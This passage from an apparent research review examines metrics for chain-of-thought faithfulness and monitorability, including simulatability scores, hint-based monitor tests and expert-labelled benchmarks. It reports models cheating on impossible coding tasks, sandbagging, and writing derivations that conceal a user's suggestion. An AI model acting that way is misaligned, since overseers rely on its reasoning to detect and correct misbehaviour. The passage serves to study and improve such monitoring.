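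To check whether the steps were empty, Li and colleagues examined 314 responses and found that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. They argue that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision. But a revision would normally have shifted the probability by more than 0.02, so the definition of a confabulated step would have excluded it. Real checks that confirmed the answer would also look exactly like the steps they found.

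Their experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing a confabulated step with text from another problem lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it by about 2 points. In a separate test, cutting the CoT at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than cutting it one or two steps away. The researchers cut at the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, which favours this result. The advantage over a nearby cut was 8 points on logical deduction but about zero on mathematics and graduate-level science, where later steps may still contain needed calculations.

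Two assumptions connect the timing score to reasoning. One is that the probability of the *correct* answer represents what the model has decided, so the method treats a model that confidently settles on a wrong answer as undecided. The other is that a word's high probability means the model has reached it as a conclusion. In one maths problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out the inequality that gave the answer, 16, while the logit lens put the probability of 16 at zero. The probability jumped to 1 at the next step, when the model wrote "the minimum value is 16". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens may have detected readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution.

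Their results on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, raise the same doubt. The models got almost none of these puzzles right without a CoT and more than 94% right with one. Yet the answer often showed up in the logit lens long before it appeared in the text, in one case from the first step of more than 30. If the model had already solved the puzzle by then, it should have needed very little of the CoT. Cutting the CoT after that first step and asking for the answer would test this.

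## Scoring reasoning by what it lets an observer predict

An accurate explanation of one decision should help a reader predict related ones. If a model answers that a nine-year-old enters the museum free because children under 12 do, a reader can guess its answer for a six-year-old without knowing how the model works internally. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

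To score an explanation, an experimenter shows an observer, usually another language model, a question, the model's answer, and a related question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the related question, then predicts it again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. The experimenter then asks the model the related question and checks both predictions against its answer. The observer has to predict what the model will say, even if the model's answer is wrong.

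In the museum case, the related question might change the friend's figure from 8 euros to 12. The model's explanation mentions only the prices on the notice, so an observer who believes it will predict "8 euros" again. If the friend's remark determined the answer, the model will answer "12 euros", and the explanation will have misled the observer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score called Normalised Simulatability Gain (NSG):

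NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations cut its errors from 30 to 21, a 30% reduction, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% would mean the observer made no errors with the explanations, and a negative score means it made more errors with them than without.

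### Real records as related questions

Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from existing datasets instead of editing questions artificially. A model might read a description of a patient and predict whether he has heart disease. The related question describes another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Other datasets covered diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, bank marketing, employees who might quit, and dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. There were 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models to explain, and five observer models. These are some of the results, averaged over the observers:

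| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models. Normalising the gain reverses the order of the two Gemini models. Pro had the larger gain in points, but Flash had the higher NSG because its answers were easier to predict without explanations, which left less room for improvement.

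Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG. It may follow simpler rules than frontier models, and simple rules are easier to describe in a paragraph. If so, a ranking by NSG partly reflects how simple the models' decisions are. Inconsistent answers also limit a model's NSG. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's actual NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for about a third of its shortfall from 100%.

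NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the pedestrian dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, the vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, though a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the vehicle continue.

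Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the models they report. The definition doesn't require that any observer was right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to help observers rather than misled them.

### Whether a model explains itself better than others can

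An explanation can help an observer predict a model's outputs without revealing anything about that particular model. For example, an observer who reads a sensible explanation of why a patient might have heart disease learns which features matter medically, and most models probably give weight to those same features.

To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher in all five families. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide.

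But the same figures show that little of the score depends on such knowledge. In the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own explanations.

The remaining advantage may not come from introspection either. A model that learned to treat chest pain as decisive will probably emphasise it in any explanation and rely on it again in the next case. It could do both without any access to how it reached the first answer. Researchers could test this by telling the model that someone else gave the answer and asking it to explain why. If that explanation predicted the model's behaviour just as well, the advantage could be explained without introspection.

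Some of the shared benefit may come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. Without an explanation, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With an explanation, they did so in 12% to 20% of those cases. Any reasonable explanation might reduce this error, whoever wrote it.

### People as observers, and other kinds of explanation

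Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They created related questions in seven ways, from having a language model write them to making controlled edits, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds". For each of 50 original questions, participants predicted GPT-4's answers to seven related ones.

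Explanations improved predictions for both people and LLM observers. The average gain was about 31 points for the weaker of two LLM observers and 15 for the stronger. The gain also depended on the type of edit. Replacing a key word with a near-synonym or broader term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker observer, while changing words such as "all" and "some" was among the best methods for the stronger one.

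These gains are much larger than those in Mayne and colleagues' study, partly because the observers started from lower accuracy. On one kind of edit, the weaker observer's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below chance for yes-or-no questions. Hong and Roth also tracked how often observers answered at all, so the overall accuracy probably counts a refusal to answer as an error. Some of the gain may therefore come from observers becoming more willing to answer.

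In a later study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of a text that most affect an answer when someone changes them. A fixed template turned each attribution into a sentence that an observer could read. Three open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models:

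| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CoT | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

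Rewording the attribution made it more fluent but much less useful to an observer than a quotation of the most influential sentence, so an explanation that reads better won't necessarily help more.

The large lead for CoTs doesn't appear in every comparison. In the January study, explanations written after the answer did slightly better than CoTs. Mayne and colleagues also found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations to users led to better predictions than their CoTs, which were over five times as long.

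### What else raises or lowers the gain

CoTs may have done so well in the second of Hong and Roth's studies because they sometimes revealed the answer to the related question. One related question was about the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The observer could read in the CoT that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and so predict that the model would decline to give a date, without learning anything about how the model reasons.

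The observer already knows the original answer, so repeating it in an explanation can't raise the score, but working through facts that answer the next question can. Llama's CoTs improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

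A strong observer may need little help from the reasoning. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2% on a smaller sample. Normalising these gains narrows the gap but doesn't close it, as the NSGs work out at 34% and 23%. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same observers.

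The choice of related questions can matter just as much. If the related question is so similar to the original that the model's answer never changes, an observer can succeed by repeating the original answer. If it is too different, the explanation no longer applies. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the observer then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation can be faithful and still give the observer no information about what the model believes about dollar bills. In their data, NSG fell steadily as the two records differed in more features.

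### From predicting answers to detecting behaviour

Someone overseeing a model often wants to know something narrower than what it will answer next, such as whether it cheated on a task. *Monitorability* is how well an observer (the monitor) can infer a specified property of the model's behaviour from its CoT. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a CoT might contain the relevant information in a form that the monitor can't understand.

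The main suite of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and others at OpenAI. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe its three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the CoT that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process tests* use questions that the model answered correctly and ask whether the monitor can find evidence of a valid route to the solution.
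- *Outcome-property tests* label a behaviour from the model's actions or output and ask whether the monitor can detect it. For example, if a programming task is impossible to complete honestly, a model that passes its tests must have cheated.

Outcome-property tests are the most relevant to catching misbehaviour, provided the labels are right. If a clever program can solve a supposedly impossible task, the test will label honest work as cheating and penalise a monitor that correctly does not flag it.

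The score, called g-mean², is basically sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and leaves 90% of honest runs unflagged scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero.

*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about g-mean², explains that the metric separates monitorability from how often the model misbehaves, which F1 doesn't. With the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would be 0.73 if 20 of 100 runs involved cheating but only 0.24 if 20 of 1,000 did, so a model could get a worse F1 just by cheating less. Precision also depends on how often the model cheats, so g-mean² leaves it out, but anyone who has to investigate the flags still needs to know it.

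Not every "monitorability score" includes both parts. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports a score based on sensitivity alone, so a monitor that flagged every CoT would get the maximum score.

### Answers that would have come anyway

As in the earlier hint tests, the model would have given some of the hinted answers without the hint, so the monitor shouldn't have to flag those.

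Suppose a model answers a question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it. It gives the hinted answer 60 times with the hint and 15 times without. The smallest share of the 60 answers that the hint could have caused is:

*R* = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75

So the hint caused at least 45 of the 60. If the monitor flags 36 of them, its raw sensitivity is 60%. *Monitoring Monitorability* divides this by *R*:

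Corrected sensitivity = min(raw sensitivity / *R*, 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

This has the same form as Chen and colleagues' correction for chance switches. The 80% assumes that all 36 flags were on the 45 answers that the hint caused. As many as 15 flags could have been on answers that the hint didn't cause, in which case only 21 of the 45, or 47%, were flagged.

Fu and colleagues prove that the true figure can lie anywhere between two such limits:

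max(0, (raw sensitivity + *R* − 1) / *R*) ≤ true sensitivity ≤ min(1, raw sensitivity / *R*)

The "true sensitivity" is the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. It can't be determined from these counts because no single run shows what the model would have answered under the other condition. More runs give more precise estimates of the upper and lower limits on the true sensitivity, but they don't close the gap between them. The gap closes only when the model never gives the target answer without the hint, so an experimenter should choose hinted answers that the model would rarely give on its own.

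The corrected score can also rise when the monitor gets no better. In the example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer without the hint 24 times instead of 15, and everything else stays the same. *R* falls to 0.60 and the corrected sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%, while the lower limit drops from 47% to 33%. Fu and colleagues found that after one kind of training, a small model's score on logic questions rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit but fell by 6.22 using the lower one. A rise in both limits is better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't prove that the true figure rose.

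Chance can also make a useless hint appear to work. If a hint has no effect, the model will still give the hinted answer slightly more often with it than without it on about half of the questions. OpenAI originally kept all such questions, but adopted a stricter rule in Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The new method splits each question's runs into two groups, using one to decide whether the hint has a clear effect and the other to calculate the score. This prevents the same chance variation from both qualifying a question and inflating its score.

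The change removed a false alarm. In one training run, the CoT seemed to become less monitorable for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many of the wrong answers late in training were ordinary mistakes, which the old rule had counted as sandbagging that the monitor missed. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified for OpenAI to report a score.

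The latest trend a developer has reported is a decline in CoT monitorability. OpenAI stated in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that its standard evaluations showed lower monitorability than for earlier models.

### Predictive value without faithfulness, and the reverse

A CoT can be useful to an observer without being faithful. Suppose the museum model learned the prices in training and answers from memory, but writes in its CoT that it takes each price from the notice. If the remembered prices match the notice, an observer who reads the CoT can correctly predict what the model will charge any family, even though the CoT misreports where the answers came from.

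Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the fact can still follow every step. They consider faithfulness hard or impossible to measure, and care about it only as far as it affects monitorability. This approach is reasonable for a team looking for specific kinds of misbehaviour, but less so for someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application, because there may be no single property to look for.

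A CoT can also be faithful but have little predictive value. Suppose a student asks the museum model for a ticket price, and the notice doesn't mention students. The model writes that it can't tell and is picking "8 euros" arbitrarily. If that is what happened, the CoT is faithful, but it won't help an observer predict whether the next student will get the same answer. Mayne and colleagues note that a perfectly faithful model would report such uncertainty, but they never saw a model do so.

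Monitorability can also rise during training without a matching rise in reasoning faithfulness. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, and monitorability often rose early in training. They attribute the rise mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depended more on the CoT. Attention is only weak evidence of what a model uses, but the result is a reason not to treat a rising monitorability score as a sign of greater faithfulness.

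*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that is easier to run, but the same caution applies. An LLM judge grades each CoT from 0 to 4 for *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Five reasoning models scored at least 95% on both. However, a model could also get full marks by working out the answer some other way and then writing a textbook solution. Emmons and colleagues reduce this risk by using only difficult problems, where the model probably needs the CoT to succeed, and they state that their scores do not measure faithfulness.

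## Checking reasoning metrics against known or labelled cases

Metrics for reasoning faithfulness often give conflicting results for the same chain of thought (CoT), and comparing them with one another can't show which is right. To find out, researchers need CoTs whose faithfulness they know by other means. They have tried editing a model so that they know which explanation fits it, asking experts to label ordinary CoTs, and planting influences that they control.

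### Two edited versions of one model

Zaman and Srivastava call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. In the Rihanna example, one version of a model is edited so that she is a researcher and another so that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The metric being tested scores the explanations "she is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" on the researcher version, where only the first should be faithful. For each such pair, *d* is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the scores tie, and 0 if it scores lower.

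Over *N* pairs of explanations, the result is:

Diagnosticity = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

A metric has a diagnosticity of 0.75 if it scores the matching explanation higher in 700 of 1,000 pairs, lower in 200, and the same in 100.

In the main experiments, the "edit" is a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it. A second method, MEMIT, changes the model's weights instead, but it can only handle facts that fit a rigid template.

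Three other tasks are harder than fact checking. In object counting, a model counts how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruits. One version of the model treats the dog as a fruit and the apple as an animal, so both versions answer two but count different things. The analogy task asks which country goes with Paris if Athens goes with Greece. A model can answer by matching capitals to countries or just by matching cities to countries. The last task has 200 questions that each require several facts, such as whether one actor has more children than another.

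### Why the preprint and the published paper disagree

The framework's results changed a great deal between the first preprint, in February 2025, and the conference paper that November. These are the fact-checking scores for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Metric | Qwen, preprint | Gemma, preprint | Qwen, published | Gemma, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
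| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.756 | 0.838 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.556 | 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, on CoTs | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.501 | 0.507 |

In the preprint, the filler test looked excellent on Qwen and far worse than guessing on Gemma, which suggested that a metric validated on one model might mislead on another. That gap does not appear in the published results, probably because Zaman and Srivastava changed the scoring. They originally scored the size of the change in the answer's probability in either direction, but later gave a higher score only when the probability fell. They acknowledge in a footnote to the published paper that this choice significantly affects the results.

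Using signed instead of unsigned changes could reverse a result. Suppose Gemma gives "no" a probability of 0.80 after reading the matching explanation, 0.70 after reading the wrong one, and 0.95 when dots replace either. The unsigned changes are 0.15 and 0.25, so the wrong explanation scores higher. The signed changes are −0.15 and −0.25, so the matching one scores higher. If ties were rare and both versions of the paper used the same runs, the rise from 0.280 to 0.893 means that a similar reversal happened in at least 61% of Gemma's pairs.

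Both explanations in the example have negative scores, so a user who treated any score below zero as unfaithful would reject both. Diagnosticity checks only whether the metric ranks two explanations correctly. A metric can do this almost perfectly and still have no usable cut-off for judging a single CoT.

The simulatability scores jumped for a different reason. The preprint gave no credit for ties, which are very common when a metric outputs only yes or no. On fact checking, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 on Qwen in the preprint and 0.500 in the published paper. If the runs were the same, the matching explanation won 8, lost 8, and tied 984 of every 1,000 pairs. The answer usually stayed "no" with either explanation and with the dots.

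A metric that assigned yes or no by coin toss would score only 0.25 under the preprint's rule, which gives no credit for ties, because it would win a quarter of the pairs and tie on half. Comparing such metrics with a baseline of 0.5 therefore made them look misleading when most were only uninformative. Giving half credit for ties fixes the comparison, but it doesn't make a metric that ties 98% of the time more useful. Recording changes in probability raised the filler test's score to 0.828 on the same task.

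These two changes also altered the metrics' ranking. Zaman and Srivastava first rated paraphrasing the most reliable metric, because it beat 0.5 by a statistically significant margin in five of eight measurements, and concluded that all the metrics they tested often failed to beat chance. In the published version, filler tokens ranked first, scoring significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models, while paraphrasing ranked last among the metrics for CoTs.

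Later papers may still cite the earlier conclusion. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, from July 2026, cites the framework as showing that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines. That is still true of most of the metrics, particularly on questions that require several facts, but no longer of the filler test. Before citing a ranking from this work, it helps to check which version it came from.

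### What the filler test's success depends on

The filler test's score is the answer's probability with the explanation minus its probability with dots in the explanation's place. One variant replaces every explanation with a single "...". If the answer is "no" for both explanations in a pair, the probability with dots is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The test's diagnosticity is then how often the model gives "no" a higher probability with the matching explanation than with the other one. The main experiments used one "..." for each character, but the two explanations have similar lengths, so roughly the same should hold.

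A simpler process could explain a high score on this comparison. The prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher. An explanation that repeats the prompt may raise the model's confidence, and one that contradicts it may lower it, whatever the model would have relied on by itself. Two further experiments by Zaman and Srivastava give some reason for concern. These are the filler test's scores on Qwen2.5-7B:

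| Edit and explanation | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt, constructed explanation | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Fact edited into the weights, constructed explanation | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Fact in the prompt, explanation by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

With explanations the model wrote itself, the filler test was close to guessing on all four tasks, and paraphrasing again scored highest. Zaman and Srivastava report no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of explanation, but they compared averages over the four tasks, and a fall from 0.828 to 0.485 on fact checking is hard to dismiss. Part of the problem is that the model's own explanations often left out the edited fact, at least in analogies and object counting. When neither explanation in a pair mentions the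 difference between the two versions, nobody can be sure that only one is faithful.

### When the edit fails

The labels are right only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava check this by measuring how well the edited model predicts each explanation. It should predict the matching one better. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, probably because facts about famous capitals were hard to edit. The researchers call their main analogy results unreliable but still include them in their overall ranking.

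Failed edits can do different kinds of damage. If a model ignores the claim that Rihanna is a researcher, neither explanation is faithful, and the pair adds only noise. But in the analogy task, the edited model is supposed to have lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which leaves "Paris is a city in France" as the faithful explanation. If the edit fails, the model may still be matching capitals, and the explanation labelled unfaithful is the true one. A metric that ordered 90% of pairs correctly would then score only 0.42 if 60% of the labels were reversed:

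0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

This makes the most striking published figures impossible to interpret. CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the prompt that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation, scored 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen for chains of thought in the analogy task. Either score could be due to the metric itself or to the failed edits.

Editing the weights with MEMIT worked better for analogies and object counting, but its success on fact checking fell by nearly half. The filler test's low fact-checking score in the middle row of the table may therefore come from bad labels. But the filler test still scored only 0.496 on object counting, where the edits had improved.

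The surprise check is weaker when the new fact is in the prompt. A model will easily predict "Rihanna is a researcher" just after reading it. That shows that the model can repeat the fact, but it could still have answered for another reason.

### Asking experts to label ordinary CoTs

Edited models give researchers control but are less realistic. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 CoTs that four models wrote for questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra, and biology, and had experts label each one as faithful or unfaithful. They wanted to know whether a user can tell if a particular CoT is faithful, which an average rate of unfaithfulness doesn't show.

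The labels divide unfaithful cases by cause into post-hoc reasoning and *spurious reasoning chains*, in which the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Spurious chains made up 58% of the unfaithful cases and post-hoc reasoning 42%. Each cause has four more specific signs, and the most common overall were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%).

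Two experts on language model reasoning labelled the CoTs in three rounds:

1. Each expert independently recorded a label, a level of confidence, and, for unfaithful CoTs, the reason and the steps at fault.
2. They discussed disagreements and cases where either had low confidence, and worked out the eight specific signs from patterns that kept recurring.
3. They checked each other's labels against the new list and discarded any case they still couldn't agree on.

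The final kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. But by then the experts had persuaded each other on the hard cases and removed those they still disputed, so these figures don't measure how often two experts working separately would agree.

Shen and colleagues used the labels to test eleven detection methods. Some alter the CoT, some use the model's output probabilities, and others ask an LLM judge. According to *Two Regimes*, the judges did best overall and the other methods were weak. Detection was harder when questions depended on specialised knowledge and when the CoTs came from more advanced models.

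A more accurate model can still have more of its CoTs labelled unfaithful. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 75.3%, yet the experts marked 26% of Qwen's CoTs as unfaithful and 22% of Llama's. Across the whole collection, however, the experts found unfaithfulness much more often in CoTs with wrong answers, which affects every score the benchmark produces.

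### How far a wrong answer predicts the label

*Two Regimes* tested how well correctness alone predicts the experts' labels, by marking every wrong answer as unfaithful and every right answer as faithful. This method requires the answer key, so it can't serve as a detector, but it provides a baseline. A metric that does no better may be detecting only wrong answers.

For a yes-or-no signal like this one, the AUROC is just the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can be worked out from the counts of each kind of CoT. The original paper and the later data release give different counts:

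| | Counts from Shen and colleagues | Release used in *Two Regimes* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faithful CoT | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful CoT | 204 | 233 |
| Right answer, faithful CoT | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful CoT | 185 | 107 |
| Share of unfaithful CoTs with wrong answers | 52% | 69% |
| AUROC of wrongness alone | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The release has more CoTs overall but 78 fewer unfaithful CoTs with right answers, so some of those must have been removed, relabelled, or counted differently. The often-quoted 69% therefore applies only to one release of one benchmark. A wrong answer is a useful predictor of unfaithfulness under either set of counts, but a clearly weaker one under the earlier set.

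The release's documentation had swapped the data's codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it before its correction in July 2026 would have reported every result for right answers as a result for wrong ones.

The first version of the study claimed that wrongness alone outperformed every purpose-built signal. The revised version added an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question and the CoT but not the correct answer, and the judge beat the baseline. These are the AUROCs on 633 CoTs for which the researchers had every measurement:

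| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLM judge | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |

The last two columns hold correctness constant, so a signal can't score well there just by detecting mistakes. On wrong answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance. But the sample is small and the interval for reversed step removal reaches 0.598, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The judge still showed some ability on wrong answers but did much better on right ones.

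Another metric used an entailment model to count the steps that nothing earlier in the CoT supported. Over all the labelled CoTs, it scored 0.62 on right answers, but counting all the steps gave much the same pattern. The advantage disappeared when the researchers divided the count of unsupported steps by the CoT's length.

Bentham and colleagues found that faithfulness scores followed accuracy across models. *Two Regimes* finds a similar link for individual CoTs, which is more of a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular CoT. It also suggests an easy precaution for any evaluation against human labels, which is to report results separately for right and wrong answers, because a single AUROC for both could come mostly from the difference between the two groups.

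### Why step removal points the wrong way

The step-removal metric deletes one step at a time and averages the effect on the answer's probability:

Score = average over steps of |*p*(answer, full CoT) − *p*(answer, CoT without that step)|

Higher scores are meant to indicate more faithful CoTs, but among CoTs with correct answers, those the experts called faithful averaged 0.230 and those they called post-hoc averaged 0.405. In about two out of three pairs of a faithful and a post-hoc CoT, the post-hoc one scored higher.

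*Two Regimes* offers a plausible explanation. A model that can solve a problem by itself will fill in a missing step, so the step seems not to matter, whereas deleting part of the rationalisation changes the answer of a model that couldn't. The metric then measures how much the model depends on the text, and this dependence is often lowest on the problems where the model reasons best.

The formula may also contribute to the reversal because it takes the absolute value of each change, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their preprint. A step whose removal makes the model *more* confident therefore counts in favour of faithfulness. Recomputing the scores with signed changes would show how much of the reversal comes from this.

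### Whether experts can label hidden reasoning

Shen and colleagues accept that their experts could not observe the model's internal reasoning, but argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces that an expert can label. However, a trace may have a cause other than unfaithfulness, and a skilful rationalisation may leave no trace.

Skipped steps are the most common sign of unfaithfulness, but they are hard to label. In the museum example, a CoT that goes straight from "three adults" to "48 euros" leaves out the arithmetic, but the model may have done it correctly and relied on the result. Whether the omission is unfaithful depends on whether a faithful CoT has to be complete, and Jia and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava about that. Labelling the CoT "unfaithful" assumes that it does, without stating the assumption.

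*Two Regimes* gives an example of the opposite failure. Llama-3.1-8B incorrectly answered E to an algebra problem. When the user suggested B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the suggestion. An expert who read only the derivation would have no reason to doubt it.

The experts could probably also see whether each answer was right, and a reader who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for faults in the reasoning. Some of the 69% may therefore come from how the experts labelled the cases. The researchers reply that the gap between right and wrong answers remains when they use the simple faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of the four-way code. This reply is weak because the label and the code come from the same benchmark and agree in nearly every case. A better test would use new annotators who can't see whether the answers are right.

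This also limits what we can conclude from the judge's success. The judge and the experts read the same text, and both may react to a skipped step or an abrupt conclusion. The judge's AUROC of 0.78 on the full set shows that a cheap model can imitate expert readers fairly well, but it isn't evidence that the judge or the experts have found out what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

Some evidence suggests that the labels capture more than surface features of the text. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict the labels. For wrong answers from Llama, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.67, while a classifier trained on the text alone was no better than chance. The probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than the judge alone. But this result comes from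 one model and 144 CoTs, and the same method found nothing reliable on wrong answers from Qwen.

### Labels that come from the experiment

When experimenters introduce an influence themselves, they don't need an expert to infer it. *Two Regimes* built a set of such cases from maths problems. If a model solved a problem unaided, its CoT was labelled genuine. If it failed, the researchers asked again and suggested the correct answer. They kept the new CoT as an unfaithful example if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Every CoT in the set therefore ends in a correct answer, so correctness can't be used to predict the label.

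Step removal was reversed here too, with AUROCs of 0.389 on Llama and 0.251 on Qwen. This is not clearly independent confirmation, because the genuine CoTs all come from problems the model could solve and the others from problems it had just failed. If step removal measures how much the model needs the text, that difference alone would reverse the scores. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the result more as support for their explanation than as new evidence about faithfulness.

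The labels are also less certain than they first appear. When the researchers asked again without a suggestion, the model solved 59% of the problems on which it had supposedly depended on the hint. In many of these cases, it may have originally solved the problem without relying on the hint, so the CoT labelled unfaithful could be a true account. Keeping only the problems that a model fails repeatedly would give cleaner labels, but only 25% to 29% of the problems remained unsolved after two further attempts.

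A quicker way to produce unfaithful CoTs is to give the model an answer and instruct it to write a justification. Probes could tell these from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but the same probes did no better than chance on the expert-labelled CoTs. Probes trained on the hint cases did transfer to Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62, but not to Qwen's. A detector can therefore do very well on rationalisations a model was told to write and still be useless on those that experts identify in ordinary output.

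Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also tested metrics that alter the CoT against constructed cases. According to *Two Regimes*, they found AUROCs below chance. This appears to conflict with Causal Diagnosticity, where the filler test performed best even though it also alters the CoT.

The difference probably comes from what each design compares. In Causal Diagnosticity, the two explanations concern the same question, model, and answer, so the model's ability to answer without any explanation is the same for both and has little effect on the result. In the expert-labelled and hint-based sets, the CoTs come from different questions, and the model's ability to answer without the CoT varies between them. A corruption test might therefore be a reasonable way to choose between two explanations of one answer but a poor way to find the unfaithful CoTs in a large set, which is what most people who audit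 a model need to do.

A developer choosing a metric should start from that intended use and then look for validation that resembles it. Success under two designs with different weaknesses is worth more than a very high score under one:

| Validation | What success establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
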